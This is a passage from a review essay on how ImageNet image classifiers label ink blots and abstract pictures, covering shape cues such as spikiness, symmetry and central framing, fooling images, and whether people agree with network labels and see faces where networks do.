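*Spikiness and animacy as potential organizing principles of human ventral visual cortex* (Coggan and Tong, 2023) used the same objects as the monkey study and found widespread responses to spikiness in people. But these responses overlapped heavily with areas for faces, bodies and scenes, and did not form the repeated maps found in monkeys. Similarly, *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) found that people's brain areas for animals and tools kept their category preferences whether the animals and tools shown were round or elongated.

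Kidder and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They recorded the electrical activity of 20 people's brains while showing them Yargholi and Op de Beeck's 52 objects, and a silhouette of each, in rapid succession. They then used a statistical classifier to predict from the recordings what kind of picture the person had just seen. The table gives its best accuracy.

| Distinction | Chance | Detailed pictures | Silhouettes |
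|---|---|---|---|
| Stubby or spiky | 50% | 57% | 63% |
| Animate or inanimate | 50% | 61.5% | 56% |
| Face, body, manufactured or natural object | 25% | 35.5% | 31% |

Information about spikiness peaked about 93 milliseconds after a picture appeared, some 25 to 30 milliseconds before the other two distinctions. Category information soon replaced it when the pictures were detailed, but with silhouettes it remained, and category explained almost none of the pattern of responses. An ink blot has even less category information than the silhouette of a real object, so its spikiness should matter more, at least in people, than results from photographs suggest. It is not known whether the same shift occurs in an ImageNet network, but this would be easy to study with the same 104 pictures.

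More recent work has tried to separate spikiness from elongation. *The coding of spiky objects in human occipitotemporal and posterior parietal cortices* (Xu and Chun, 2025) compared matched pairs, such as a tripod and a camera or a crane and a penguin. It found three areas of the human brain that responded more to the spiky object and none that responded more to the stubby one. *Spikiness and inanimacy mediate tool representation in the human occipitotemporal cortex* (Hu, Chun and Xu, 2026) then showed that an area that responds to tools lay inside the region for spiky inanimate objects. The result held without the elongated objects, so projecting points seem to matter more than length. An experiment on whether long blots attract particular labels should therefore also test compact blots with many points.

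### Mirrored photographs and symmetric filters

To measure mirror symmetry, one can flip a picture left to right and correlate the result with the original. If $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of a pixel, $x'_{ij}$ the brightness at the same place in the flipped picture and $m$ the average brightness, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (x_{ij} - m)(x'_{ij} - m)}{\sum_{i,j} (x_{ij} - m)^2}$$

A picture that is symmetric about its vertical midline has $r = 1$, and random noise has an $r$ close to 0.

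On a blank background, the measure mixes symmetry with position. Suppose a black blot covers a share $f$ of a white picture, and a share $o$ of the picture is black both before and after flipping. The formula then becomes $r = (o - f^2)/(f - f^2)$. If the blot covers 20% of the picture and is perfectly symmetric, but sits so far to one side that it doesn't overlap its reflection, $r$ is −0.25. If a blot of the same size is lopsided but sits in the middle, so that two thirds of it overlaps its reflection, $r$ is 0.58. To separate symmetry from position, one has to calculate $r$ inside a box around the blot, about the blot's own axis.

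Many ImageNet classes show symmetric things from the front. They include "mask" and six kinds of butterfly, but no bat. Nobody appears to have published a symmetry score for every class.

Training programs commonly flip photographs at random, so networks also train on mirror images. A flipped photograph of a teapot is still labeled "teapot", so the network learns to give a picture and its reflection similar outputs. This tolerance of flipping is a different ability from recognizing symmetry. A program that only counts dark pixels gives the same answer for a picture and its reflection, but it can't tell a symmetric blot from a lopsided one.

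The same caution applies to a finding about network weights. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called *kernels*, over the picture. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, averaged all the kernels in each layer and compared the average with its reflections and rotations. In ImageNet networks such as VGG-16 and Inception-v3, the averages were close to symmetric in nearly every layer after the first. Training produced this symmetry, since random starting weights lacked it. Randomly flipping the training images increased it.

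Because the average kernel is symmetric, a layer as a whole favors no direction, though individual kernels still do. Most kernels cover only a few positions at a time, so they don't compare the left half of a picture with the right. The symmetry of the average kernel helps explain why a network might respond similarly to a blot and its reflection, but the responses don't match completely. When Alsallakh and colleagues flipped the input of a network that labels every pixel, 91.4% of the pixels kept the matching label. Changing how the network handled the borders of the picture raised this to 93.6%.

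### Can a feedforward network detect symmetry?

In *Symmetry perception by deep networks*, Sundaram, Sinha and colleagues (2021) tested symmetry detection directly. They made random-noise pictures in which the right side either mirrored the left or did not, and placed an uninformative band down the middle. A wide band leaves useful pixels only near the edges, so a network has to compare distant regions. Ten people sorted new pictures almost perfectly after seeing a handful of examples, with no mention of symmetry.

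The networks did much worse. In one test, the researchers froze the features that six feedforward networks and one recurrent network had learned from ImageNet, and trained only two new layers on top. The training pictures had either no band or a band 4 pixels wide, and the test pictures had bands of other widths. All the networks performed poorly, which suggests that features learned from ImageNet contain little usable information about symmetry. When the researchers retrained whole networks, several reached top accuracy on the widths used in training and also handled some similar widths, but accuracy fell by 20% to 50% for bands of 14 to 18 pixels. In a second set of experiments, only recurrent networks, which process a picture in repeated steps, could handle unfamiliar widths.

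Bonneh and Tyler (2025), in *The canonical deep neural network as a model for human symmetry processing*, judged VGG-16 more favorably, using a more sensitive measure. Without training anything, they gave the network patterns of random dots, some mirrored about an axis, and calculated how much each layer's response differed from its response to fully random dots. As a control, they cut the symmetric patterns into small blocks and shuffled the blocks.

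The effect was absent in early layers, appeared in the middle of the network and peaked in layer fc6, which corresponds to the AlexNet layer that the spiky-to-stubby axis comes from. Bonneh and Tyler estimate that even the peak response would distinguish symmetric from random patterns with only about 75% accuracy, whereas people tell them apart almost perfectly in a tenth of a second. The effect in fc6 was stronger for a vertical axis than for a horizontal one, as it is in people who see the patterns only briefly. The patterns were otherwise identical, so this difference must come from the training photographs, in which upright symmetric things are common.

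The most informative test added a gap between the mirrored halves. In the middle layer, the effect dropped to zero once the gap was four dots wide, so that layer had responded only to structure right beside the axis. In fc6, the effect also dropped, but then stayed at the same reduced level out to the widest gap of 32 dots. That level corresponds to about 66% correct, by the same conversion that gives 75% at the peak.

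The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sundaram and colleagues asked whether a readout trained on some layouts would work on others, while Bonneh and Tyler asked whether symmetry affects the responses at all. Symmetry could affect them too faintly or irregularly for later layers to use. Together, the results point to a weak long-range signal and a stronger one close to the axis. Neither study recorded ImageNet labels.

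### Ink blots and the fold

The difference between near and far matters for ink blots because folding the card creates new shapes along the crease. An edge that meets the crease at a slant becomes a point or a notch, a spot beside the crease becomes a pair of spots, and a curved stroke becomes a ring or a heart. Bonneh and Tyler compare the axis to a totem pole of stacked faces and creatures. A network could label a blot from one of these small figures without comparing the blot's left and right sides.

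MetaMind's system labeled two of the six imitation Rorschach blots "mask". All six were symmetric, with no asymmetric version for comparison, so the results can't show whether symmetry affected the labels. A useful follow-up would alter the strip along the fold and the outer parts of the blot separately.

| Strip along the fold | Outer parts | If the symmetry of the whole blot produces the label | If small figures on the fold produce it |
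|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | Right side replaced with a different outline | Label changes | Label stays |
| Scrambled | Left alone | Label stays | Label changes |

Scrambling and replacing also introduce new edges, which alone may change a label. To check for this, the experimenter should make the same alterations to lopsided blots and count how often their labels change. Based on the gap experiment, labels seem more likely to depend on the fold, but that experiment used random dots rather than blots.

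The outer edge of a blot also matters, at least to people. In *Seeing shapes in seemingly random spatial patterns*, Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2017) studied the ten blots that Hermann Rorschach published in 1921. Rorschach dripped ink on a card, spread it with a pen, then folded the card and pressed. The spreading determined the large shapes, and the pressure made ink creep through the fibres, which produced the fine, ragged edge. Edges formed this way tend to be *fractal*, meaning they look similarly rough at different magnifications.

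Taylor and colleagues measured the roughness by laying grids of squares over each outline and counting the squares that contained part of it. For a fractal edge the count grows as the squares shrink, according to

$$N(L) \propto L^{-D}$$

where $L$ is the width of a square and $D$ is the *fractal dimension*. A smooth line has a $D$ of 1, and a line so crinkled that it fills the plane has a $D$ of 2. The five blots in plain black ink came out between 1.11 (Blot One) and 1.23 (Blot Five). The five coloured blots didn't follow the formula closely, probably because each colour had spread differently.

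The researchers then compared these values with old records of what people had seen in the blots. A catalogue by the psychologist Marguerite Hertz lists between 170 and 300 different things that 1,050 young people reported for each black blot. People had named more kinds of things for blots with smoother edges. Separate records from 1953, which give the average number of answers per person, showed much the same trend.

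Five blots is a small sample, and the blots differ in many ways besides roughness. Taylor and colleagues therefore made 24 fractal pictures by computer, with $D$ from 1.05 to 1.95, and asked 23 students how many shapes they could make out in each. Roughness had a significant effect on the number (p = 0.03), and students again reported the most shapes in pictures with a low $D$. They gave only a number, so the experiment doesn't show what they saw or whether they saw the same things. Taylor and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding left-right symmetry to computer-made fractals increased pareidolia, so a blot's symmetry and the roughness of its edge may both contribute to the shapes people see.

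A classifier gives one label however rough a blot is, so roughness can't reduce the number of things it reports. If roughness affects the classifier, it should change which labels come first. VGG-19 often labelled silhouettes with serrated edges as curly-haired dogs, and it might do the same with a rough blot. The network would receive most of the relevant detail. If Blot Five, which is 17.5 centimetres wide, fills a picture 224 pixels across, its fractal structure ranges in size from about 2 pixels to about 35.

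Roughness also interferes with the measurement of spikiness, because the length of a fractal edge depends on the length of the ruler used to measure it. With a ruler a tenth as long, the outline of Blot Five becomes $10^{0.23}$, or 1.7, times longer, and $P^2/(4\pi A)$ nearly triples. For Blot One, the same ratio rises by only about two thirds. Comparisons of spikiness therefore need a fixed ruler length, and comparisons of long and short blots should also keep the roughness of the edge constant.

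### Mass at the centre

Central mass is the share of a picture's dark area that lies in a central region, such as a square half as wide and half as high as the picture. That square covers a quarter of the picture, so evenly scattered ink gives 25%, while a small blot in the middle gives 100%. The distance between the ink's balance point and the picture's centre is an alternative measure, but it can mislead because a large ring can balance at the centre with no ink there.

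Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and *Corner Cases* (2025) scores every ImageNet class on how strongly its pictures show this tendency. Standard preprocessing reinforces the central bias, since the usual central crop removes the outer 49% of a 3:2 photograph. The random crops used in training partly counteract this because they often leave an object off to one side.

How much framing matters depends on the picture. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave six networks up to 324 versions of each picture, made by combining 36 sizes with nine crop positions. They counted a picture as solved if a network labeled any version correctly. The best network solved over 98% of ImageNet's validation pictures, so framing causes many of the ordinary errors.

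To look for a centre bias, Taesiri and colleagues calculated this generous accuracy for each of the nine positions. The central position scored highest in every collection they tested. The gap between the centre and the worst position ranged from about 1 to 5 percentage points across ImageNet and two collections of sketches and artistic renditions. It was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a network had misclassified them, and 23 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses.

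The test shows where in a picture the useful information lies, so the small figure doesn't prove that ImageNet networks ignore position. ImageNet's objects fill over a third of the frame on average, so most crops include a good part of the object wherever they are taken. The large gaps likewise reflect how people took the photographs more than how the networks behave. A more suggestive result for blots is that zooming out, which shrinks a picture and surrounds it with blank padding, helped most with sketches and artistic renditions. For simple drawings, then, the size of the subject within the frame affects the answer.

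Moving an object while keeping its size is a more direct test of the network. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) did this with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. In one photograph, the network labeled a small bird "junco" with a probability of 74%. After a large shift towards the edge, "junco" fell to 0.7% and "ostrich" rose to 99%. For a lizard, "agama" fell from 66% to 6.7%, behind "mud turtle" at 26%. The paper presents these as drastic cases, so they don't show how often shifts have such large effects. Shifting a picture also cuts off background on one side and adds filler on the other, and either could have contributed to the changes.

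VGG-16 may be unusually sensitive to position because its fc6 layer, which receives a 7 × 7 grid of features, has separate weights for each of the 49 positions. It can therefore learn to give a feature more weight in the middle of the image. A ResNet averages over its feature grid before computing the logits, which discards most information about position. If central mass affects labels, the effect should be larger in VGG-16 than in ResNet-50.

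A blot in the middle of a white card also has blank margins on every side, and a network may respond to those instead. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a network with a class "aeroplane", which is not an ImageNet label. Adding plain borders to make pictures of other things square raised their "aeroplane" scores. Borders at the top and bottom had more effect than borders at the sides, probably because photographs of aircraft have empty sky above and below. An ImageNet network might similarly give "airliner" or "kite" a higher score for any dark shape on a plain background.

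### Twelve cells to separate the cues

No published study appears to vary elongation, symmetry and central mass together and record all 1,000 ImageNet outputs. An experiment that did so would take little compute. It could combine three aspect ratios (1:1, 2:1 and 4:1) with symmetric or lopsided blots, placed in the centre or offset, for 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. The 4:1 ratio is well beyond the stretching that random crops produce in training.

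Suitable pictures could have these properties:

- Each is 224 × 224 pixels from the start, so that no cropping is necessary.
- The boxes around the blots measure 60 × 60, 85 × 42 and 120 × 30 pixels. All have about the same area, and every blot contains the same amount of ink.
- Half of the longer blots stand upright and half lie flat. Otherwise elongation would always go with one orientation.
- Every edge has a fractal dimension of about 1.2, close to that of the black Rorschach blots. The program draws each outline at its final proportions, because stretching an outline would alter its roughness.
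- A lopsided blot keeps the left half of a symmetric one and gets a right half from another blot.
- An offset blot lies 50 pixels to the side of the centre and 50 pixels above or below it.

If the ink is spread evenly within the boxes, the central square holds 93% to 100% of it for centred blots and 36% to 39% for offset ones. Elongation therefore barely changes central mass. With 100 starting outlines, the 12 cells contain 1,200 pictures, and every blot appears in both positions.

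The experimenter should compare logits as well as top labels, after subtracting each picture's average logit. The effect of symmetry on "mask", for instance, is the average of this adjusted logit over the six symmetric cells minus its average over the six asymmetric ones. With 1,000 labels, about 50 would pass the usual 5% test for each cue by chance. To guard against this, the experimenter could select the responsive labels with half of the outlines and test them on the other half, or have people rate all 1,000 classes for elongation, symmetry and central framing before anybody runs a network.

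| Cue | Result that would support it | Result that would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Elongation | Labels for long things rise from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, whether or not the blot is symmetric or centred | The same labels rise for compact blots with many points, or for short pieces of straight edge |
| Symmetry | Labels for symmetric things rise for symmetric blots at every aspect ratio | The rise disappears when the strip along the fold is scrambled |
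| Central mass | Labels for centrally framed things fall when the same blot moves off centre | The same labels fall when the blot stays put and only the colour or texture of the margin changes |

The cues could also interact. If symmetry increased butterfly labels only when the blots were centred, the network might be responding to symmetry about the middle of the picture, as in a photograph of a butterfly from above, rather than about the blot's own axis. If the network tended to label long blots "nail" when upright and "nematode" when flat, orientation would also be a cue.

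A network could also give nearly all 1,200 pictures the same label, with an effective number of labels close to 1. Its adjusted logits might still shift with every cue, which would mean that the network responds to the layout of the blots, but usually too weakly to change the label from its default class.

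## Whether people see the same objects in abstract images

If a classifier labels an abstract picture "starfish" because it resembles a starfish, people should be able to guess the label. If they can't, the network has either used something that people ignore or fallen back on a default class. Psychologists have run this test several times and disagree about the result. Most of their pictures came from a computer search for images that would get a particular label, so the results may not apply to ink blots, which nobody designed for a network.

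### Pictures evolved to get a label

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made the best-known pictures of this kind. They called them *fooling images*, meaning pictures that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a class with high probability. Their search used AlexNet and imitated evolution:

1. The program keeps an archive with one place for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each place holds the picture that has so far got the highest probability for that class.
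2. It takes a picture from the archive at random and makes random changes to it.
3. It runs the changed picture through the network and compares all 1,000 probabilities with the records in the archive.
4. The new picture takes every place where it beats the record, and the process repeats for thousands of generations.

The researchers tried two ways of changing a picture. In the first, the program started from random noise and altered pixels one by one, producing pictures that looked like television static. Even after 20,000 generations, the median probability across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. In the second, a small mathematical function computed each pixel's colour from its position, and the program altered the function. A sine wave in the function produces stripes, and a bell curve can produce mirror symmetry. These regular pictures reached a median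 of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the regular pictures contain a fragment of their target. The "starfish" picture has the orange of a starfish against the blue of water, and the "baseball" picture has red stitching on white. The fragments often repeat, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the label's probability often fell a little. The extra copies often helped even though no real object has so many, which fits VGG-19's success with the scrambled camel.

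The search did worst on classes 157 to 286, which are mostly dog breeds but also include cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The network trained on so many dogs and cats that it may have learned them more thoroughly than other things, which would make it harder to fool. Or the softmax may divide the probability among similar breeds, because a picture that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" tends to raise it for "Blenheim spaniel" too. If the top label's logit is 3 higher than that of one similar label and far higher than all the others, the top label gets a probability of 95%. If ten similar labels trail by 3, it gets only 67%, although its own logit hasn't changed. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog labels would help distinguish the explanations, since a high total would mean that the search had found a doglike picture but not one specific to a single breed.

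Different networks sometimes gave the same picture the same label. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the regular pictures evolved on either one. Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet on 20.7% of the pictures evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random agreement would be about 0.1%, so the pictures must contain something that several networks use.

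### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the names a machine had given to pictures. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and that its answers were sometimes surprising. For most experiments, they recruited a new group of 200 people online.

The first experiments used 48 of the regular pictures. Each picture appeared above two labels, the one the network gave it and one the network gave another of the 48. People chose the network's label for the picture 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 pictures. A crude cue such as colour could explain this, since a golden blob fits "bagel" better than "pinwheel". To test this, Zhou and Firestone next offered the network's first and second choices for each picture, such as "bagel"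 and "pretzel". People still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the pictures.

In a third experiment, people saw all 48 labels at once. For 63% of the pictures, the network's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with 10.4% for guessing. Another group was asked what each picture was, with no mention of a machine, and agreed with the network about as often.

People saw eight of the static-like pictures together, plus a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static-like picture that matched best. Agreement with the machine was above chance for 81% of the observers, and for 75% of the images people's most common choice was also the machine's first choice. Zhou and Firestone mention that these pictures often contain a small object-like patch, usually near the middle, visible on close inspection. People also did better on later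 trials. The researchers attribute this to practice, but the same eight pictures remained available throughout, so people who had matched the easy ones could also have ruled them out later.

### How much agreement there was

The 81% figure is the share of observers who counted as agreeing with the network, not the share of pictures on which they agreed. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalyses the data and explains how observers were counted. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing yields one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, as did half of those with exactly one. If everyone guessed at random, the figure would be about 45%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

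Under the same rule, blindfolded people would score about 46% on the static pictures. The actual score of 81% is clearly better, but the average observer matched only 2.3 of the eight pictures, compared with one expected from guessing.

The table gives average agreement, which is easier to interpret. The first four rows are from Zhou and Firestone's experiments, as recalculated by Dujmović and colleagues, and the last two are from a new experiment.

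| Pictures | What people chose from | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 regular pictures | The network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same 48 | The network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same 48 | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 8 static-like pictures | Eight pictures for each label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 of the regular pictures | The network's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% |
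| The same 10 | The network's label and three similar ones | 28.5% | 25% |

For the last row, Dujmović and colleagues chose alternative labels from the ImageNet list that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, the network had labeled a picture containing a bright orange curve "volcano". The alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a glowing orange shape. With alternatives like these, people's agreement with the network fell almost to chance. The network's options had included the same alternatives and the rest of the ImageNet list, yet it had given its label over 99% confidence.

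People's agreement with the network also depended on which picture they saw. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several pictures for each class, so Dujmović and colleagues asked people which one looked most like the class and which looked least like it. New participants then tried to pick out each picture's label from random alternatives. They did far better than chance on the pictures chosen as most like their class and worse than chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

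They also made their own images of static by starting from random pixels and adjusting them until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. People were shown three of these images and asked which one matched a label. They did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image.

### What survives the reply

Picking the alternatives by hand makes the test demanding and biases it against agreement. If an experimenter offers the three most plausible alternatives to the right answer, agreement will fall for almost any unclear picture, including a blurred photograph of a wolf shown with the labels for huskies. In a later experiment, the alternatives were based on other people's suggestions for the same pictures, and the first author had already removed pictures that plainly showed their target. The orange curve can therefore resemble a volcano and still score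 near chance, if it looks at least as much like a lighter.

The resemblance between people's labels and the network's is therefore real but loose. People can often tell from a colour, a curve or a repeated part that a label belongs to the right general category, and their 10.1% agreement with the network is far above the 2.1% expected by chance. But they usually can't tell which specific label the network returned. A few pictures are easier, such as one evolved for "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. Dujmović and colleagues found, however, that agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures when people could choose from all the labels. Agreement also depended on how the pictures were made, with some for static from one method and none for static from another.

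Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as though it *is* a dog, and that a network has no way to express the difference. The people in their experiments couldn't express it either, because they were picking the best of the labels on offer. That task is much closer to what a classifier does than to spontaneously seeing a dog in a cloud.

### Ink prints made for several networks

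Tom White wrote a program that draws with a limited number of ink strokes and varies their position, thickness and colour. As described in *Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019), the program scored its drawings with six ImageNet networks at once and searched for those that got the strongest response for a chosen class. White then printed the results and photographed the prints, so any effect had to persist through both steps.

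A print made for "tick" (the parasite) scored highly for that label on all six networks used in the search and on seven others. On one of those seven, it got a stronger response than any of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of ticks. White compares the prints to cartoons, which leave out detail and exaggerate what remains. The result is good evidence that different networks respond to the same features. It doesn't show that the print looks more like a tick than a photograph does, because an image can score highly without closely resembling the object.

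To find out whether people also respond to the prints, White showed twelve students four pairs of them. For each pair the students chose between "chicken", "tripod", "cabbage" and "starfish", and all twelve got every pair right. A student who used each answer once at random would get all four right one time in 24, so luck can't explain the result. But the options were very different from each other, which made the task easy. Offering "broccoli" and "cauliflower" beside "cabbage" would have been a better test, and four classes are too few to show how many of the prints people would recognise.

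Still, the prints did much better than the static that Dujmović and colleagues made, perhaps because of the drawing program. A search that can change each pixel separately can use patterns that people don't notice, but the drawing program limited the search to bold strokes, with shapes and colours that anybody can see. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes a similar gap for images synthesised to match a concept in a model. People can recognise the images for many concepts, but not reliably, and the paper treats recognition by people as a stricter requirement than recognition by a second model.

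The features that people fail to notice may still have some influence on how they judge images. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that faint changes made to mislead networks also slightly shift people's answers when they choose which of two side-by-side pictures looks more like, for instance, a cat.

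### Pictures made for a label and pictures found

In all of these experiments, a program started with a label and searched for a picture to match it. Pareidolia works in the opposite order, since the cloud is already there when somebody sees a camel in it. Trying thousands of pictures and keeping the highest scorer produces an extreme case that shows what *can* trigger a label. This may be very different from what a network usually returns for similar pictures. The evolved static includes an image confidently labeled "robin", whereas unselected noise mostly gets labels such as "doormat". DeepDream's dogs also belong with the generated pictures.

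For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two ImageNet classifiers would give it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". All the classifiers had extra training that makes their labels stable under small changes to the pixels. The pictures contain object-like forms, many of them hard to name. Sixty people took part, and each picture was judged by ten of them, who chose between its two labels.

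The four classifiers that the pictures targeted agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because each choice by a person agreed with one of the two competing classifiers and disagreed with the other. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. When the researchers tested the same four on pictures made to divide other classifiers, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Seventeen further classifiers, which had no role in making the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

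A classifier can therefore do no better than chance on pictures made to exploit it and still agree with people a good deal on pictures made for another purpose. The gap of 14 percentage points between classifiers and people is the better estimate of how much they differ on unclear images. It may still overstate the difference for an ordinary blot, because the search chose these pictures for making classifiers disagree with each other.

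Fewer studies in this area use unmodified pictures. *When will AI misclassify?* (2023) reports five experiments with unmodified photographs that many recognition systems get wrong. For example, a system might label a bird casting a shadow as a "sundial", or a straw beach umbrella as a "broom". People could predict which photographs systems would mislabel and which wrong label a system would give. Because the photographs had not been altered to suit a network, the wrong labels evidently reflect resemblances that people can see. However, the photographs were selected because systems failed on them, and they show real objects rather than abstract images.

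The closest evidence for abstract pictures is a set of examples in Nguyen and colleagues' paper. They come from PicBreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and then name the results. The pictures are generated by the same kind of mathematical function as the regular fooling images, but people selected them. AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the person had given. The paper gives examples but no rate, and people had probably steered their pictures towards recognisable things, which makes them more like drawings than inkblots.

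A proper test for blots would be easy to run. An experimenter could run a few hundred unselected blots through a network, then show people each blot with its own label and another blot's label and ask them which is its own. Because both labels come from the network, a class it assigns by default would appear among both the right and wrong answers, so people couldn't use it to guess.

### What people report without a list

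People also differ from one another, which limits how well any network could match them. The young people in Hertz's catalogue named up to 300 different things in a single Rorschach blot, while one person typically reports one to three. Taylor and colleagues point out that people are much more consistent in *how much* they see. In the records from 1953, the number of answers healthy people gave to five of the blots correlated at 0.88 with the number they gave to the other five. In other research, people rated how easily images came to mind in a pattern, and their ratings agreed with one another's and with their own a year later. The number of different answers doesn't show how often two people name the same thing, because most people could share one answer even when the full list is long.

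The kind of picture also affects the answers. Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues (2026), in *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, showed 81 healthy adults three natural images and one image of white noise, each for five minutes. They were asked to let their imagination run free, draw everything they could see except the objects really present, and say what each thing was. They drew a median of nine things per image, with no significant difference between natural images and white noise. The number drawn in a single image ranged from two to 42.

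Nearly 40% of the things people reported seeing were animals. The researchers sorted the answers into 19 categories and used the language model GPT-4 to combine these into three groups. The table gives each group's median share.

| What people reported | Natural images | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Natural world, including animals, people and faces | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Things people make, such as tools and vehicles | 14.5% | 27.6% |
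| Abstract or imaginary things, such as letters and dragons | 10.4% | 11.0% |

Göbel and colleagues suggest that people piece together living things from the lines and shapes in natural images, whereas noise offers so little to work with that people rely more on general knowledge. They note that the two kinds of image also differ in colour and in their balance of coarse and fine detail, so the cause is uncertain. *You Don’t See What I See* argues that the balance of detail matters. In clouds and many other natural scenes, coarse detail is stronger than fine detail in a regular proportion. This stimulates the early stages of vision fairly evenly, which may make accidental matches with familiar things more likely.

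In the magazine article *Why we see animals everywhere* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2026), Aleksandra Eberhard-Moscicka, one of the researchers, says, "Our brain never sees nothing." The experiment only weakly supports this. All participants had seen examples of pareidolia beforehand and then had five minutes and a pen, so they were unlikely to leave the page empty. The method measures what people can find when asked, so its results are more comparable to the output of a classifier that must give a label than to what someone sees when glancing at a cloud.

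A program that ignored the picture and chose ImageNet labels at random would name animals almost exactly as often as people did, because animals make up 39.8% of the labels. A matching share is therefore not evidence that a classifier sees what people see. When four older networks were given Gaussian noise, only 33 of their 4,000 answers were animals, less than 1%, whereas animals were still the most common thing people reported in white noise.

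The order in which people reported objects also matters when comparing them with classifiers. People tended to draw human figures early in the five minutes and tools late. A classifier's top label is a single answer, so it should be compared with the first thing each person drew. Human figures would make up a larger share of those first drawings than of the whole session's, and tools a smaller share.

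## Illusory faces in a vocabulary with no word for face

People readily see faces in electrical outlets, parked cars and wood grain, but ImageNet-1k has no label for a face. Only three of its 1,000 classes are kinds of people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". A classifier limited to these classes can't output "face" even if its features respond to an illusory face much as they do to a real one, so its labels alone don't show whether it represents the face.

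Judging by their names, the labels closest to "face" are "mask", "ski mask", "gasmask", "oxygen mask", "jack-o'-lantern" and "totem pole". A mask photographed from the front often has two eyes above a mouth, so "mask" may be the closest label a classifier has to "face". This is another possible reason, besides symmetry, why MetaMind's system labeled two ink blots "mask".

Class names can be a misleading guide to which labels a face will favour, however, because real faces appear in photographs from many ImageNet classes. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues used a face detector and paid workers to mark every face. They found at least one in 17% of the photographs, including 97.5% of those for "bridegroom" and over 90% for "volleyball" and "military uniform". The share averaged 58.9% for clothing classes and 1.7% for birds. By Bayes' rule, the presence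 of a face should raise the logit of a typical clothing class relative to that of a typical bird class by about $\ln(58.9/1.69)$, or 3.6. An illusory face might therefore push a classifier towards "military uniform" instead of "mask". Nobody appears to have published the top ImageNet labels for a large set of illusory faces, so it isn't known which happens more often.

### Features without a label

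Networks can develop features for things that their labels don't name. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes a VGG-16 trained to classify photographs by kind of place, without object labels. One of its units still responded much more strongly to airplanes than to other things.

One can look for something similar with faces by keeping a network's features and training a new last layer on labeled examples to score "face". If this single layer can separate faces from objects, the features already contained the necessary information. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with five ImageNet networks in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They retrained only the last layer, using about 25,500 photographs, to choose between "face" and "object". All five networks classified more than 97% of new photographs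 correctly.

The researchers then tested the networks on 300 photographs of illusory faces. The networks labeled 13% to 20% of them "face", compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. The ordinary objects came from a different collection and were not the same kinds of object, so other differences between the photographs may have contributed to the gap. The many "object" answers are also hard to interpret, because an electrical outlet is an object even when it looks like a face, and the networks could give only one of the two labels.

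Zhao and colleagues say their networks had no experience of human faces because ImageNet's faces had been blurred. This is probably a mistake, since the standard collection contains all the faces that Yang and colleagues counted, and the blurred version is a later alternative. The difference may not matter much, because when Yang and colleagues trained networks on the blurred version, accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point, and the features the networks learned were about as useful for classifying facial attributes.

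### Which training tasks make illusory faces resemble real ones

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks of the same design, VGG16, on different tasks, using photographs of 1,714 people and of 423 ImageNet object categories. One network learned to name both the people and the objects. Two others each learned only one of these tasks. Of another two, one learned to name the people but put all objects in a single "object" class, and the other learned to name the objects but put all people in a single "face" class.

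They compared the networks with existing magnetic recordings of brain activity from 22 people who had viewed 32 real faces, 32 illusory faces and 32 similar objects without a face. For each of the 4,560 possible pairs of these 96 pictures, one can calculate how much the brain's responses differ and how much a network's features differ. One can then correlate the two sets of differences, even though a brain and a network have no units in common.

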